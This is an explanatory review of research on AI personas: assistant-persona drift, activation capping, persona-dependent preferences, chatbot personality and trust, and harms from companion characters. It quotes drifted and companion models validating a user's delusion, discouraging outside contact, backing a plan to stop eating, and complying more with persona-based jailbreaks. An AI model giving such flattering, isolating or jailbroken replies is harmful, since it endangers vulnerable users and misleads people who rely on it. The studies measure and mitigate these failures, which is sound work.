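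Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect most of a model's goals to belong to characters it simulates. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has, and reusing a simulated person is an easy way to learn to act like an assistant. Neither reason is conclusive. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman level without human examples, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour without a character. Developers are also doing more post-training, which gives such behaviour more opportunity to develop.

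One experiment shows how hard it is to decide between the pictures. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless maths problem and a seriously harmful task. The model completed the message with the result that selected the maths problem 88% of the time, and the result that selected the harmful task 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the pretrained model typically gave each result about half the probability. The model was writing the user's words, so the assistant's preferences had affected text outside the assistant's own part.

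A supporter of the shoggoth picture could say the network itself has acquired these preferences, while a supporter of the operating-system picture could say the assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues don't think their evidence settles the matter, and expect the answer could change as training changes.

*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* warns that a far more intelligent successor to current assistants might not end up with human values, because even if an assistant has a humanlike character now, it wouldn't learn and grow as a human does. Evidence about current assistants can't rule this out.

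### Mapping the characters a model can play

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tried to locate the default assistant among a model's other characters. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and made a vector for each role as follows:

1. With help from a Claude model, they listed 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each.
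2. The model they were studying answered 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role.
3. A judge model marked whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all.
4. The researchers discarded replies that didn't play the role and separated full from partial role play.
5. They averaged the activations at a middle layer over the remaining replies.

They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the main direction had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts near one end and roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant near the other. The roles fell in nearly the same order in each model, with correlations above 0.92.

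The default assistant was only 3% of the way in from one end of this direction, but much nearer the middle of the next nine. The main difference between a model's characters therefore seems to be how much they resemble the assistant.

The researchers used this finding to define the Assistant Axis:

Assistant Axis = mean activations of the default assistant − mean of the vectors for full role play

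This is the same kind of subtraction that produces a persona vector, but it compares whole characters instead of a single trait. To test the axis, the researchers steered the models along it. When Qwen was told to act as an economist, it normally still wrote that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the assistant, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

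The axis is partly present before post-training. When Lu and colleagues steered pretrained Gemma and Llama models towards the assistant end, the models more often described their job as one like therapist or consultant, and less often as a religious one. The default assistant seems to inherit much of its character from helpful professionals in the training text, and to acquire its identity as an AI later.

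However, the directions that separate personas accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary replies. Much of the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the text.

### Which conversations cause drift

A written character can fade during a long conversation, and so can the default assistant. Lu and colleagues studied this by having three other models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind and up to 15 turns in each. The models they tested had no system prompt, so any drift was away from their default persona.

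All three models stayed close to the default assistant persona when they helped with code or writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened whichever model played the user.

| Messages that kept the model near the assistant | Messages that moved it away |
|---|---|
| Requests for a specific task, such as a checklist | Pressure to reflect on its own nature |
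| Technical questions | Demands to describe what its experience feels like |
| Requests to edit or shorten text | Requests to write in a particular voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Disclosures of emotional distress |

The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how much that position changed from the previous reply. So the position depends more on what the user has just written than on the model's previous position, and a practical question may return the model to the assistant persona.

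Drift can have serious consequences. In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another simulation, it told a traumatised user that it would be with them forever, and didn't encourage them to talk to anyone else. Companion apps invite similar emotional conversations, although the models tested here weren't companion products.

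To measure the risk, the researchers combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to start 2,750 conversations. They followed each first reply with 440 harmful requests, one at a time. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the model complied with the request, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

Distance from the assistant accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation, so it is a warning sign rather than a measure of danger. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon complied more often. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely harmful. The experiment also used assigned roles, so it doesn't show how often a model that drifts naturally becomes harmful.

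### Drift during long coding sessions

The assistant's manner can change during coding work. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long work sessions, most of them coding, in which an AI agent used tools and edited files. They copied one session of 9,643 steps at 12 points and asked 23 models unrelated questions after the copied text, such as which programming language they liked best. For comparison, they also questioned the models after meaningless text of the same length.

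A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant. Of the 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after the meaningless text. One model that normally writes that it has no preferences chose Python. The change often appeared by the earliest point the researchers tested, so it didn't need thousands of steps to build up.

This is compatible with the findings of Lu and colleagues, who measured activations in chats of at most 15 turns, while Ding and colleagues measured style after real work. A favourite programming language is harmless, but some models became wordier and broke formatting instructions, which can matter when other software has to read the output. Ding and colleagues restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they tested by inserting a short exchange that reminded the model of its role. Control experiments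 suggest that the interruption itself may account for much of this effect.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also developed a way to limit drift, which they call activation capping. Steering adds the same push whatever the model is doing, whereas capping acts only when the activations have moved too far from the assistant:

new activations = old activations − v × min(old activations · v − τ, 0)

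Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed on it. The function "min" takes the smaller of its two values. If the activations are above τ, that value is 0 and nothing changes.

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), τ is 2 and the activations are (1, 0.5). Their position on the axis is 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, which is 1 below the limit. The formula therefore adds v once and gives (1.6, 1.3). The new position is 1.6 × 0.6 + 1.3 × 0.8 = 2, which is the limit.

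The researchers set τ so that a quarter of the positions in the models' earlier replies were below it. They applied the formula at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When they replayed the troubling conversations with capping, Qwen gave a more measured account of AI consciousness and gently suggested that the isolated user talk to other people.

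The 60% figure comes from prompts that use personas to defeat a model's refusals, not from conversations that drifted naturally. About 40% of the harmful replies remained. The replayed conversations are only a few examples. None of the models used extended reasoning or was among the most capable available, so the method may work differently in current products. The researchers also doubt that a single direction can capture everything about the assistant.

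As with steering, a pharmacy that rents its model can't use capping. A developer could, but capping might make some fictional characters less convincing. Margaret would probably lose little because she is already a helpful professional, whereas a ghost in a game is at the opposite end of the axis. Lu and colleagues didn't test how capping affects harmless role play.

### Whether preferences change with the persona

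A model can be said to have preferences if it reliably chooses some tasks over others. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, asked whether these preferences belong to the model or to the character it is playing. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between pairs of tasks, and used the choices to give each task a preference score. They then fitted a formula that predicts the score from the model's activations:

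predicted score = activations · preference vector + constant

For new tasks, the predictions correlated with the default assistant's actual scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. The researchers then applied the same formula while the model played other personas.

The choices changed with the persona. An evil persona's preferences were slightly opposed to the assistant's, with a correlation of −0.15. Yet the formula the researchers had fitted only to the assistant predicted the evil persona's preferences with a correlation of 0.24. If the formula captured only what the assistant likes, that correlation should have been negative. The prediction is weak, but it suggests that the model represents both personas' preferences in partly the same way.

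Steering Gemma gave stronger evidence. As Gemma chose between two tasks, the researchers added the preference vector to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Across six personas, the probability that Gemma chose a task rose from about 5% with the strongest steering against it to about 95% with the strongest steering towards it. In open-ended conversations, steering with the same vector appeared to make the evil persona more evil.

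The method didn't produce a similar effect in Qwen, and the formula didn't transfer between Qwen's default assistant and a version the researchers had trained to be sadistic. Shared preferences may therefore be a feature of smaller models, or of characters created by prompts rather than training.

Gilg and colleagues also looked for preferences that stay the same whichever character the model plays, as the shoggoth picture might predict, but found no clear sign of any. That counts slightly against a single agent behind all the characters, although their method could have missed one. It also creates a problem for safety monitoring, because the output of a detector built from the assistant's activations may mean something different when the model plays another character.

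The default assistant can still limit what a character does. *ANIMASK* compared characters' decisions in stories with what the same model chose without the persona. In about three choices out of four, the model's default was already something the character would accept. Where the two differed, the model held back when the character would have pressed on. This caution would suit Margaret, but a company that wanted a bolder character might get one that sounds bold but acts as cautiously as the assistant.

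## What personality does to user trust

How bold or careful a chatbot sounds may not reflect how cautiously it acts or whether it makes mistakes, but users often have little else to judge it by. Many companies choose a chatbot's manner hoping that people will trust the product more. The evidence that this works is mixed, and researchers have rarely checked whether users' trust was justified.

### Three meanings of trust

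Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that the word "trust" hides an important difference. Users may trust a chatbot because it writes fluently or seems to understand them, and neither of these shows that it deserves their trust. It helps to separate three things:

- Perceived trust is how far users say they trust an agent.
- Reliance is acting on what the agent tells them, such as taking a painkiller without asking the pharmacist.
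- Warranted trust is trust that matches how reliable the agent actually is.

Suppose Margaret gives the right opening hours 99% of the time but is right about drug interactions only 80% of the time. One customer finds her charming, trusts her completely and takes a drug she recommends. That trust is warranted only for opening hours. A second customer doesn't trust her much but follows her advice because the pharmacist is busy. A third trusts her but still reads the leaflet first. In a survey, the second customer would report the least trust, although the third relies on Margaret less.

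Distrust can also be unwarranted. A customer who ignores a correct allergy warning because Margaret sounds like a machine has misjudged her too.

### What a trust questionnaire asks

Most experiments measure only perceived trust. *The Bots of Persuasion*, which tested chatbots that asked for charitable donations, used 12 statements that people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives one statement from each of the four groups of statements.

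| Group | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Risk | "It is risky to interact with the Conversational Agent." |
| Benevolence | "I believe that the Conversational Agent will act in my best interest." |
| Competence | The agent "performs its role as a charity representative very well" |
| General trust | "I can trust the information presented to me by the Conversational Agent." |

The score for perceived trust comes only from the three statements in the last group. None of the 12 statements is about whether the person checked anything the chatbot wrote. After a three-minute chat, people have little basis to judge whether the chatbot acts in their best interest. The answers are useful as a record of people's impressions, but two chatbots could get the same score even if one is right far more often than the other.

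### The argument for a trusted personality

A company that designs a personality to build trust, and believes that this is good for its users, seems to assume three things:

1. A well-designed personality raises perceived trust.
2. Users who trust an agent more rely on it more.
3. Their reliance is warranted.

If all three are true, the personality helps users benefit from a reliable agent. If only the first two are true, it makes people follow the agent whether or not it is right, which may still suit the company.

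### Similar and opposite personalities

Much of the older evidence on the first assumption is about matching an agent's personality to its user's. Social psychologists have often found that people are drawn to others who resemble them, an effect called similarity attraction. The rival idea, complementarity, is that people prefer someone with traits they lack.

Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee (2001) tested similarity attraction with computer-generated voices on a book-buying website. Extraverts and introverts heard a voice that sounded either extraverted or introverted. According to Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2022), in *User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use*, extraverts preferred the extraverted voice. Northeastern University's *Vibe Check* adds that the effect was weaker with text, which has no pitch or speed to convey personality.

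A year earlier, Katherine Isbister and Nass (2000) had found the opposite with an on-screen character. They varied whether its words and posture were extraverted or introverted. People tended to favour a character whose personality was unlike their own, and they preferred characters whose words and posture matched each other.

Michael Shumanov and Lester Johnson (2021) studied about 57,000 dialogues between real customers and a company chatbot. They varied the chatbot's choice of words to make it more extraverted or more introverted. Customers engaged more with the chatbot when its extraversion matched theirs. They also bought more, but only in interactions that involved some social gain.

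This study is the strongest support for similarity because it is large and uses real purchases, though it covers one trait and doesn't measure trust. Purchases are also a doubtful sign of warranted trust. Customers who buy more from a chatbot that resembles them may have found what they needed, or the resemblance may have made them less careful.

### Whether the agent's role explains the difference

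People may want different things from an agent in different roles, which would reconcile these findings. A voice that reads book reviews only has to be pleasant to listen to, so one with a personality similar to the listener's may do well. In a conversation, a quiet user may need an agent that keeps it going.

*From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that preferences change with the task. Its 60 participants used a chatbot with sliders for the eight traits that Kovačević's team had found in GPT-3. Each participant discussed a stressful deadline, a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich, and how to lead a difficult team. Participants set all the sliders before each conversation and could then change one slider after every exchange.

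Participants wanted high serviceability in every task. For the nightmare, most also settled on a chatbot high in profoundness, engagement and decency. For the leadership problem, the largest group chose high serviceability and decency but kept the other traits lower. People also disagreed within a task. When they discussed the deadline, 47% settled on a lively, engaged partner and 38% on a calm assistant high only in serviceability.

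This makes the role explanation plausible, but an earlier result counts against it. If people prefer conversation partners who complement them, dominant people in the 1995 experiment by Nass, Moon and colleagues should have preferred the submissive computer, but they preferred the dominant one. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by changing only the characters' role and checking whether the preference reversed.

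### Preferences over several days

Most of these studies observe people for a single short session, and people may tire of a manner they liked at first. Völkel's team had 34 people use each of three stress-tracking chatbots for four days. The researchers wrote every chatbot message in advance. The extraverted chatbot used emojis, exclamation marks and phrases such as "let's catch up", the introverted one was brief and formal, and the third was in between.

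After 12 days, 62% of participants ranked the extraverted chatbot first. Many called it friendly, though others found it "overfamiliar" or "annoying". Yet people wrote more to the introverted one. They used about 36 words to describe a stressful event to the average chatbot and about 16 more with the introverted version. The increase for the extraverted version was about 9 words, which could be due to chance. Participants' stated preferences were therefore a poor guide to how they behaved. The study didn't measure trust.

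Participants' own personalities had no significant effect on which chatbot they wanted to use again, but with 34 people the study could have missed a small effect. It was also a weak test of introversion, because participants rated the introverted chatbot 3.3 out of 5 for extraversion, almost the same as the average one (3.4). They seem to have read its formality as conscientiousness, so a designer who wants a reserved chatbot may end up with one that seems efficient instead.

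### How much personality to show

Language models let researchers change an agent's manner without writing each reply. In *Vibe Check*, 150 American adults had ten minutes to plan a day trip to New York with a GPT-4o chatbot. The researchers set all the Big Five traits to low, medium or high, with neuroticism reversed so that "high" meant emotionally stable. Each version had 50 users.

Average trust on a seven-point scale was 5.30 for the low version, 5.79 for the medium one and 5.52 for the high one. The medium version scored significantly higher than the low one, but its lead over the high one could easily be due to chance. The statement in the paper's abstract that the medium version significantly outperformed both extremes is therefore only partly true for trust. Differences between the versions accounted for about 4% of the variation in trust.

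The low version of the chatbot had little warmth or discipline and was emotionally unstable. Its lower score may show that people dislike a careless, unfriendly assistant rather than that they want a moderate amount of personality. The researchers would have had to change the traits one at a time to distinguish between these explanations.

The study also measured how well each user matched the chatbot, with this formula:

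alignment = 1 − √(sum of the squared differences on the five traits) ÷ √80

Each trait is scored from 1 to 5, so the largest possible distance is √80 and the alignment lies between 0 and 1. For example, a user might score 4 for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and 3 for extraversion and emotional stability. The medium chatbot counts as 3 on every trait, so the differences are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the alignment is 1 − √3 ÷ √80, or about 0.81. The same user's alignment is 0.34 with the low version, which counts as 1 on every trait, and 0.63 with the high version, which counts as 5.

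Better-aligned users trusted the chatbot more, with a correlation of 0.29. But as the example shows, an ordinary person is automatically closest to the medium version, so the correlation partly reflects people's greater trust in that version. Once the version was accounted for, alignment explained only another 2.5% of the variation in trust, which was barely significant, so this is weak evidence for matching a chatbot to its user.

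### Shared opinions and shared personality

A much larger experiment varied an agent's personality and its views separately. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the UK talk to GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a disputed subject, such as higher taxes for the rich or the use of animals in research. The researchers told the model to be extraverted or introverted and to argue for or against the proposal, in randomly assigned combinations.

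The chatbot's personality made almost no difference to average trust, which was 3.42 out of 5 for the extraverted version and 3.37 for the introverted one. Users also didn't trust a chatbot more when its personality was similar to their own. Introverts trusted the introverted chatbot less than extraverts did (a correlation of 0.19 between extraversion and trust), while introverts and extraverts trusted the extraverted one about equally.

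Eder's team suggests that introverts found it hard to keep a conversation going with an equally reserved chatbot. That would fit complementarity, but extraverts did not prefer the introverted version. The researchers also note that people may have grown used to outgoing assistants.

Similarity of opinion had a clearer effect on trust than similarity of personality. The more someone favoured a proposal beforehand, the more they trusted the chatbot that argued for it (a correlation of 0.29) and the less they trusted the one that argued against it (−0.24). In a direct comparison, the standardised effect on trust was 0.22 for similarity of opinion and −0.07 for similarity of personality.

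The effects are modest and come from short conversations with little at stake, and the study tested only one trait, extraversion. But they fit Brennan and Cheong's distinction between style and stance, because what the chatbot argued mattered more to people than how it sounded.

People also misjudged the chatbot's influence on them. They rated it as more persuasive when it agreed with them, but their opinions moved further towards its position when it disagreed. An agreeable chatbot has less room to change anyone's mind, although only 3% of participants were already at the end of the opinion scale. Some of the movement may be a statistical effect, since people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. The size of this effect is unknown because the experiment had no group that answered twice without a conversation in between.

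### Letting users choose

If no single personality suits everyone, a company could let people set their own. Participants in the study with the sliders trusted their adjustable chatbot more than they had trusted automation in general. The average trust score rose by 0.28, from 3.57 before the study to 3.85 afterwards, and the likely range for the true gain is 0.15 to 0.40.

Jayasiriwardene and colleagues conclude that using the system increased trust, but the scores from before and after don't measure the same thing. The first questionnaire asked about automated agents in general, so participants might have had a bad telephone menu in mind as easily as ChatGPT. The second asked about a capable GPT-4.1 chatbot that they had just used for most of an hour. The study had no group with a fixed personality, so it can't rule out that trust would have risen just as much without the sliders.

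The participants' comments give some reason to think control matters. Several compared the chatbot to a close friend, and some asked for ready-made personalities or to be able to move several sliders at once. People may well feel better about an agent they have shaped. They may also trust it too much as a result, even though moving a slider for profoundness doesn't make the model better informed.

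The first assumption is only partly true. An unpleasant or careless manner can reduce trust in an agent somewhat, but trust differs little among reasonably pleasant versions, and matching the agent's personality to the user's has little or no reliable benefit. Dregger and colleagues' phishing experiment fits this pattern, since making the chatbot more machine-like didn't measurably change whether people trusted its recommendation.

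### From trust to decisions

Testing the second assumption requires evidence about what people do. *The Bots of Persuasion* comes closest to providing it, though giving money to a chatbot's cause is different from relying on its advice. In the experiment, 360 people from the EU and the UK talked for three minutes to Alex, a GPT-4o chatbot representing an invented wildlife charity. Alex was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional, giving eight combinations. Each person then decided how much of an imaginary €10 to donate.

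Trust didn't differ significantly between the eight styles (p = .06), and neither did donations (p = .07). If style made no difference, gaps in trust at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff. Both results are close to that cutoff, so the study doesn't rule out an effect of style, but any effect is probably small.

When the researchers grouped the chatbots by attitude, people trusted the pessimistic ones slightly less, by 0.22 points on the five-point scale. Yet they tended to give those chatbots more money, a difference that was borderline significant.

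This complicates the second assumption, because across all participants, people who trusted Alex more also donated more. Each extra point of trust was associated with an extra €0.97 in donations, even after controlling for how competent, kind and risky people found Alex. If pessimism affected donations only through trust, it should have reduced them by about €0.21 per person (0.22 × 0.97). It seems to have raised them in some other way.

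The researchers suggest that the pessimistic Alex encouraged donations by lowering people's mood. People who talked to it felt 1.85 points worse on a nine-point scale, and may have donated to feel better. Psychologists disagree about how well this explains generosity, and the experiment didn't test it. The result is still a useful warning to designers that an agent can influence people without winning their trust.

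The link between trust and donations may not be causal. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after deciding how much to give, so someone who had just given €8 had a reason to think well of the chatbot that asked for it. Sympathy for the charity's cause also predicted donations about as well as the four ratings of Alex combined. No one lost real money, which probably made everyone more generous.

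People didn't always recognise the styles. In a separate check with 193 people, 89% recognised whether Alex was optimistic or pessimistic, but only 59% recognised whether it was authoritative or submissive. When Alex was both optimistic and submissive, fewer than a quarter saw it as submissive, perhaps because a cheerful apology sounds confident. Some of the eight styles were therefore more alike than intended, which would hide real differences in trust.

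### Whether the reliance was warranted

The third assumption has the least support, because none of these experiments measured whether people were right to trust the agent. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, participants who agreed that Alex's information was trustworthy were mistaken, however pleasant Alex was, because the charity didn't exist and the researchers had told the chatbots to fabricate realistic data and stories.

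In the opinion experiment, the extra trust participants placed in a chatbot that agreed with them was unwarranted. It can be reasonable to trust a source more when it agrees with you, because if you are right, a source that agrees is more likely to be right too. But the researchers had assigned the chatbot's position at random, and the same model argued both sides, so its agreement was no evidence of its reliability.

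A chatbot that learns to please its users would have the same advantage. Customers who believe that ibuprofen is safe for them might trust Margaret more if she agreed. The problem gets worse if the manner that wins trust also reduces accuracy, as the warmth training by Ibrahim and colleagues did. People attached to a companion chatbot may be even less inclined to check what it tells them.

Gulati and Oliver suggest thinking of a chatbot as a skilled salesperson whose goals come from the company that runs the chatbot. To show why this matters, they compare chatbots with factory machines, whose operators receive training, learn what the machine can't do and see how often it fails. Chatbot users usually get none of this, so they judge the chatbot by its fluency, friendliness and speed instead.

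The comparison with sales is a little too broad, since some operators have little to gain from misleading anyone, and a pharmacy also has professional duties. But it is worth asking whether the comparison fits a particular agent. A customer who thinks of Margaret as a retired nurse may forget that she works for a shop that sells ibuprofen.

### How children judge their own chatbots

Children sometimes use "trustworthy" in another sense. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) studied 115 primary, middle and high school students who built 119 chatbots. The students wrote each chatbot's purpose and rules, and set its confidence, transparency, formality and assertiveness to low, medium or high.

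Ten of the 34 hobby chatbots that middle-school pupils built were meant to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil built a science chatbot and one that gave false answers, and called both "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do pretty well". Another pupil turned up the confidence of a chatbot that was supposed to be wrong, but kept it at medium for one that was supposed to be right, so that users could correct it.

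The pupils have a point, because people do trust a tool to do its job. The builder of a joke chatbot knows that it gives false answers and can rely on it to do so. A classmate who doesn't know this might believe the answers, particularly if the builder has made the chatbot sound confident. Whether trust is warranted therefore depends on both how the agent behaves and what the user thinks it is for.

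Ozturk's team also had a language model score 1,568 messages from 61 chatbots. Only 45% of the messages adequately served the purpose that a pupil had written down for the chatbot.

Younger children made their chatbots sound more confident. On a scale from 1 to 3, average confidence was 2.68 in primary school, 2.62 in middle school and 2.29 in high school. High-school pupils set transparency higher, at 2.59 compared with 2.18 in primary school and 2.28 in middle school, perhaps because they had learned that an honest source admits its limits.

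Age isn't the only possible explanation, though. The primary-school children took part in a summer programme at school, the middle-school pupils in a two-day camp and the high-school pupils in an online course. The researchers also relied on the youngest children's settings and their teachers' notes instead of interviewing them. The study is better evidence of the different ways children think about trust than of how their thinking develops.

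### Designing for warranted trust

A designer who wants users' trust to be warranted needs to know how reliable the agent is at each task, which no trust questionnaire can measure. The pharmacy would have to test Margaret's answers on opening hours, doses and drug interactions separately. Her manner should then reflect the results, so she sounds sure about the hours and sends customers to the pharmacist about interactions.

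Some evidence suggests that changing how a chatbot responds can make people less likely to accept its mistakes. Ozturk and colleagues cite a study in which learners accepted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot expressed uncertainty. Eder and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on bad advice when the system delayed its recommendation or waited for them to ask. Ozturk's team proposes showing children how confident an answer sounds beside how accurate it is, and letting them compare a kind chatbot that is wrong with a cold one that is right.

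Gulati and Oliver want agents to point out their limits, offer alternatives and disclose any commercial purpose. *Vibe Check* suggests that in areas such as health and finance, designers might limit how much personality an agent expresses, or even encourage some distrust.

To find out whether such a design works, researchers would have to include wrong answers and record what people do with them. A simple measure is:

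discrimination = share of correct answers followed − share of wrong answers followed

Someone who follows every answer or none scores 0, and someone who follows only the correct answers scores 100 percentage points. The table uses invented results for two equally accurate versions of Margaret.

| Measure | Warm version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, out of 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
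| Correct answers followed | 95% | 90% |
| Wrong answers followed | 70% | 40% |
| Discrimination | 25 points | 50 points |

The plain version is better for customers, unless the few extra correct answers they ignore when using it are the important ones, but an ordinary trust survey would favour the warm version. To run such a test with real customers, the pharmacy would have to use harmless questions or step in before anyone acted on a wrong answer about drugs.

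Critics of this approach can reply that honesty may drive users away. Gulati and Oliver themselves expect that many people would trust chatbots less if the chatbots disclosed their error rates and how they use personal data. Some might then give up a tool that would have helped them. A stress tracker does people no good if they stop opening it, and Völkel's participants had a clear favourite. If a chatbot hedges every answer, users also can't tell which answers are doubtful.

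The last objection is a reason to improve warnings by attaching them only to the answers that need them. The first objection is more serious, but a fall in trust is a loss only if people had trusted the agent no more than it deserved. It is unclear how often this is true, because most studies measure users' trust but not the agent's accuracy.

A company can also avoid making safety depend on trust. The pharmacy could keep Margaret friendly and have separate software display a fixed allergy warning whenever a customer with a recorded allergy asks about a related drug. The customer would see the warning whatever Margaret's manner and whether or not they trusted her.

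## Role-played characters and the harm they can do

A fixed allergy warning works for the pharmacy because staff know in advance which mistake they fear most. The makers of companion apps don't know this, because people talk to the characters about anything, often for months. A role-played character is a persona that a model enacts other than its default assistant, such as a film villain, a friend or a romantic partner. Margaret is a mild example. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Character.ai had over 28 million monthly users by mid-2024, and that Replika had over 30 million registered users.

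Role-played characters can do three kinds of harm:

- **Harmful content** is objectionable material, such as torture or racial abuse, in what everyone involved treats as a story.
- **Harmful advice** reaches a user who has a real problem. A partner character might praise the user's actual plan to stop eating.
- **Relational harm** comes from the relationship itself. The user may come to depend on the character, see less of other people, or grieve when the company changes the character or closes the app. Every single message may be harmless.

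### The argument that it is only fiction

Defenders of role play can argue that users, like readers of crime novels, know the characters are invented, so what a character says isn't advice and harms nobody. How well this defence works depends on what the user is doing.

A character that encourages violence works well as a villain in a story. One participant in Deng's study acted out a fight with Sukuna, a manga villain, and described cutting off an enemy's limbs. The character urged the participant on, and the participant's mood improved. Nobody planned to hurt anyone in real life, and a villain who objected to violence would have ruined the scene.

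A character can still affect users who know it is invented. Another user told the researchers about venting to a harsh character whose replies became increasingly "toxic". The user said the character stayed "in my head" afterwards, and they became more likely to answer people bluntly. This is one person's account, but it describes an effect on real relationships.

A third user asked Walter White, the drug maker from *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die or go to prison. The character chose death, which fit the role. But this participant was in the group with the most depression, loneliness and anxiety, and the question could have been about the plot or the participant's own life. Deng and colleagues warn that the software couldn't reliably distinguish the two.

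A "therapist" character is harder to defend. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists therapists among the characters that people use on Character.ai. A user who knows the therapist is fictional can still describe a real panic attack and try whatever the character suggests. Some suggestions help, and several of Deng's interviewees credited characters with calming them down or getting them to break a task into steps. But advice that can help a real person can also hurt one, so a company can't take credit for the good advice and dismiss the bad advice as fiction.

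The defence is weakest when a user tells a partner character that they have been hurting themselves. A despairing reply might suit a tragedy the user is writing, but if the disclosure is true, the user is in danger and is hearing despair from a character they may love. A partner who supports the user whatever happens is convincing in the role, but could be disastrous for someone who is self-harming.

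The claim that a character's lines aren't advice therefore fails when users write about their own lives. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the other two claims. Someone can know that a character is invented, never ask it for advice, and still spend every evening with it instead of with friends.

### Simulated users on Replika and Character.ai

Researchers can't ethically send people in crisis to an app to see what happens, so Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, simulated them:

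1. They wrote descriptions of nine users: a man and a woman each with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or an eating disorder, and one male "incel", a member of an online community of men who blame women for their lack of relationships. A clinical psychologist chose the most suitable descriptions.
2. A Gemini model played each user on a paid Replika account, with Replika as the boyfriend or girlfriend. They began with small talk so that the account had a history.
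3. The simulated user then raised risky subjects in conversations of up to 15 turns. A second program scored each message before sending it and asked for a rewrite if it was out of character or off the subject.
4. GPT-5 labelled each of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful or not, taking into account what the user had just written.

About 15% of the replies were harmful. This average includes the small talk, so the rate in the risky conversations was higher.

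| Simulated user | Harmful replies overall | Subject with the highest rate among those specific to this user |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder | 26.6% | Extreme exercise after eating, and feeling judged for not eating (62.5% each) |
| PTSD | 14.5% | Drinking every night to cope with flashbacks (56.2%) |
| Depression | 11.6% | Withdrawing from other people (46.9%) |
| Incel | 7.5% | Violent fantasies (31.2%) |
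| Anxiety | 7.3% | None (0% for all four subjects) |

Replika's usual fault was agreeing with users, and it was rarely hostile. In 91% of its replies, it supported the user or echoed what the user had written. When a user with an eating disorder planned to eat nothing the next day, Replika promised support "in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what". It told a withdrawn, depressed user, "You don't need anyone else." When users stated an intention to do something risky, ranging from self-injury to dangerous sexual role play, 65.8% of the replies were harmful.

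Replika did much better when the danger was obvious. None of its replies were harmful in the conversations about active suicidal thoughts, and 6.2% were harmful when a user disclosed self-harm. Some of the harmful replies treated self-injury as an understandable way to cope. Replika may have done better in these conversations because the company has safeguards for recognisable crises but not for someone who quietly skips meals or stops seeing friends.

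The researchers repeated the test with two ordinary partner characters on Character.ai and judged 35.7% of 1,586 replies harmful. They avoided characters with names such as "Toxic Girlfriend", which would have raised the rate. Two characters can't represent a whole platform, so the comparison with Replika is rough.

The exact percentages are also uncertain. When people checked 250 of GPT-5's labels, they disagreed with about 13%, which is nearly as large as Replika's harm rate. The label also doesn't separate mildly bad replies from dangerous ones. Finally, the second program made the simulated users keep returning to the risky subject, whereas a real person might change the subject or log off.

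Some of the replies counted as harmful may have had harmful content without harming anyone. All nine users tried a sexual role play in which they introduced a knife, and 48.6% of the replies were harmful. If the conversations were about equally long, this subject accounted for more than a quarter of all Replika's harmful replies. One could reasonably object that two adults may write such a scene as fiction, but that objection doesn't apply to the eating disorder results, where the user described a real plan.

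### Whether the character's role matters

Deng's team built their own app with 500 of the most popular Character.ai characters, running on GPT-4.1. For a week, 102 adults in Australia chatted every day and reported their mood on an emoji scale before, during and after. They then stopped chatting for a week. They also completed a depression questionnaire at the start, after the first week and at the end.

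The researchers sorted participants into four groups by their depression, loneliness and anxiety scores, and sorted characters into four roles. Mentors and supportive friends improved mood in every group, by 0.25 to 0.75 points. The other two roles had less consistent effects.

| Group | Mood change with an antagonist | Mood change with a romantic partner |
|---|---|---|
| Few symptoms (57 people) | +0.19 | +0.30 |
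| Mainly anxious (12 people) | +0.80 | +0.82 |
| Mild distress (10 people) | +1.17 | 0.00 |
| High on all three measures (23 people) | +0.31 | −0.12 |

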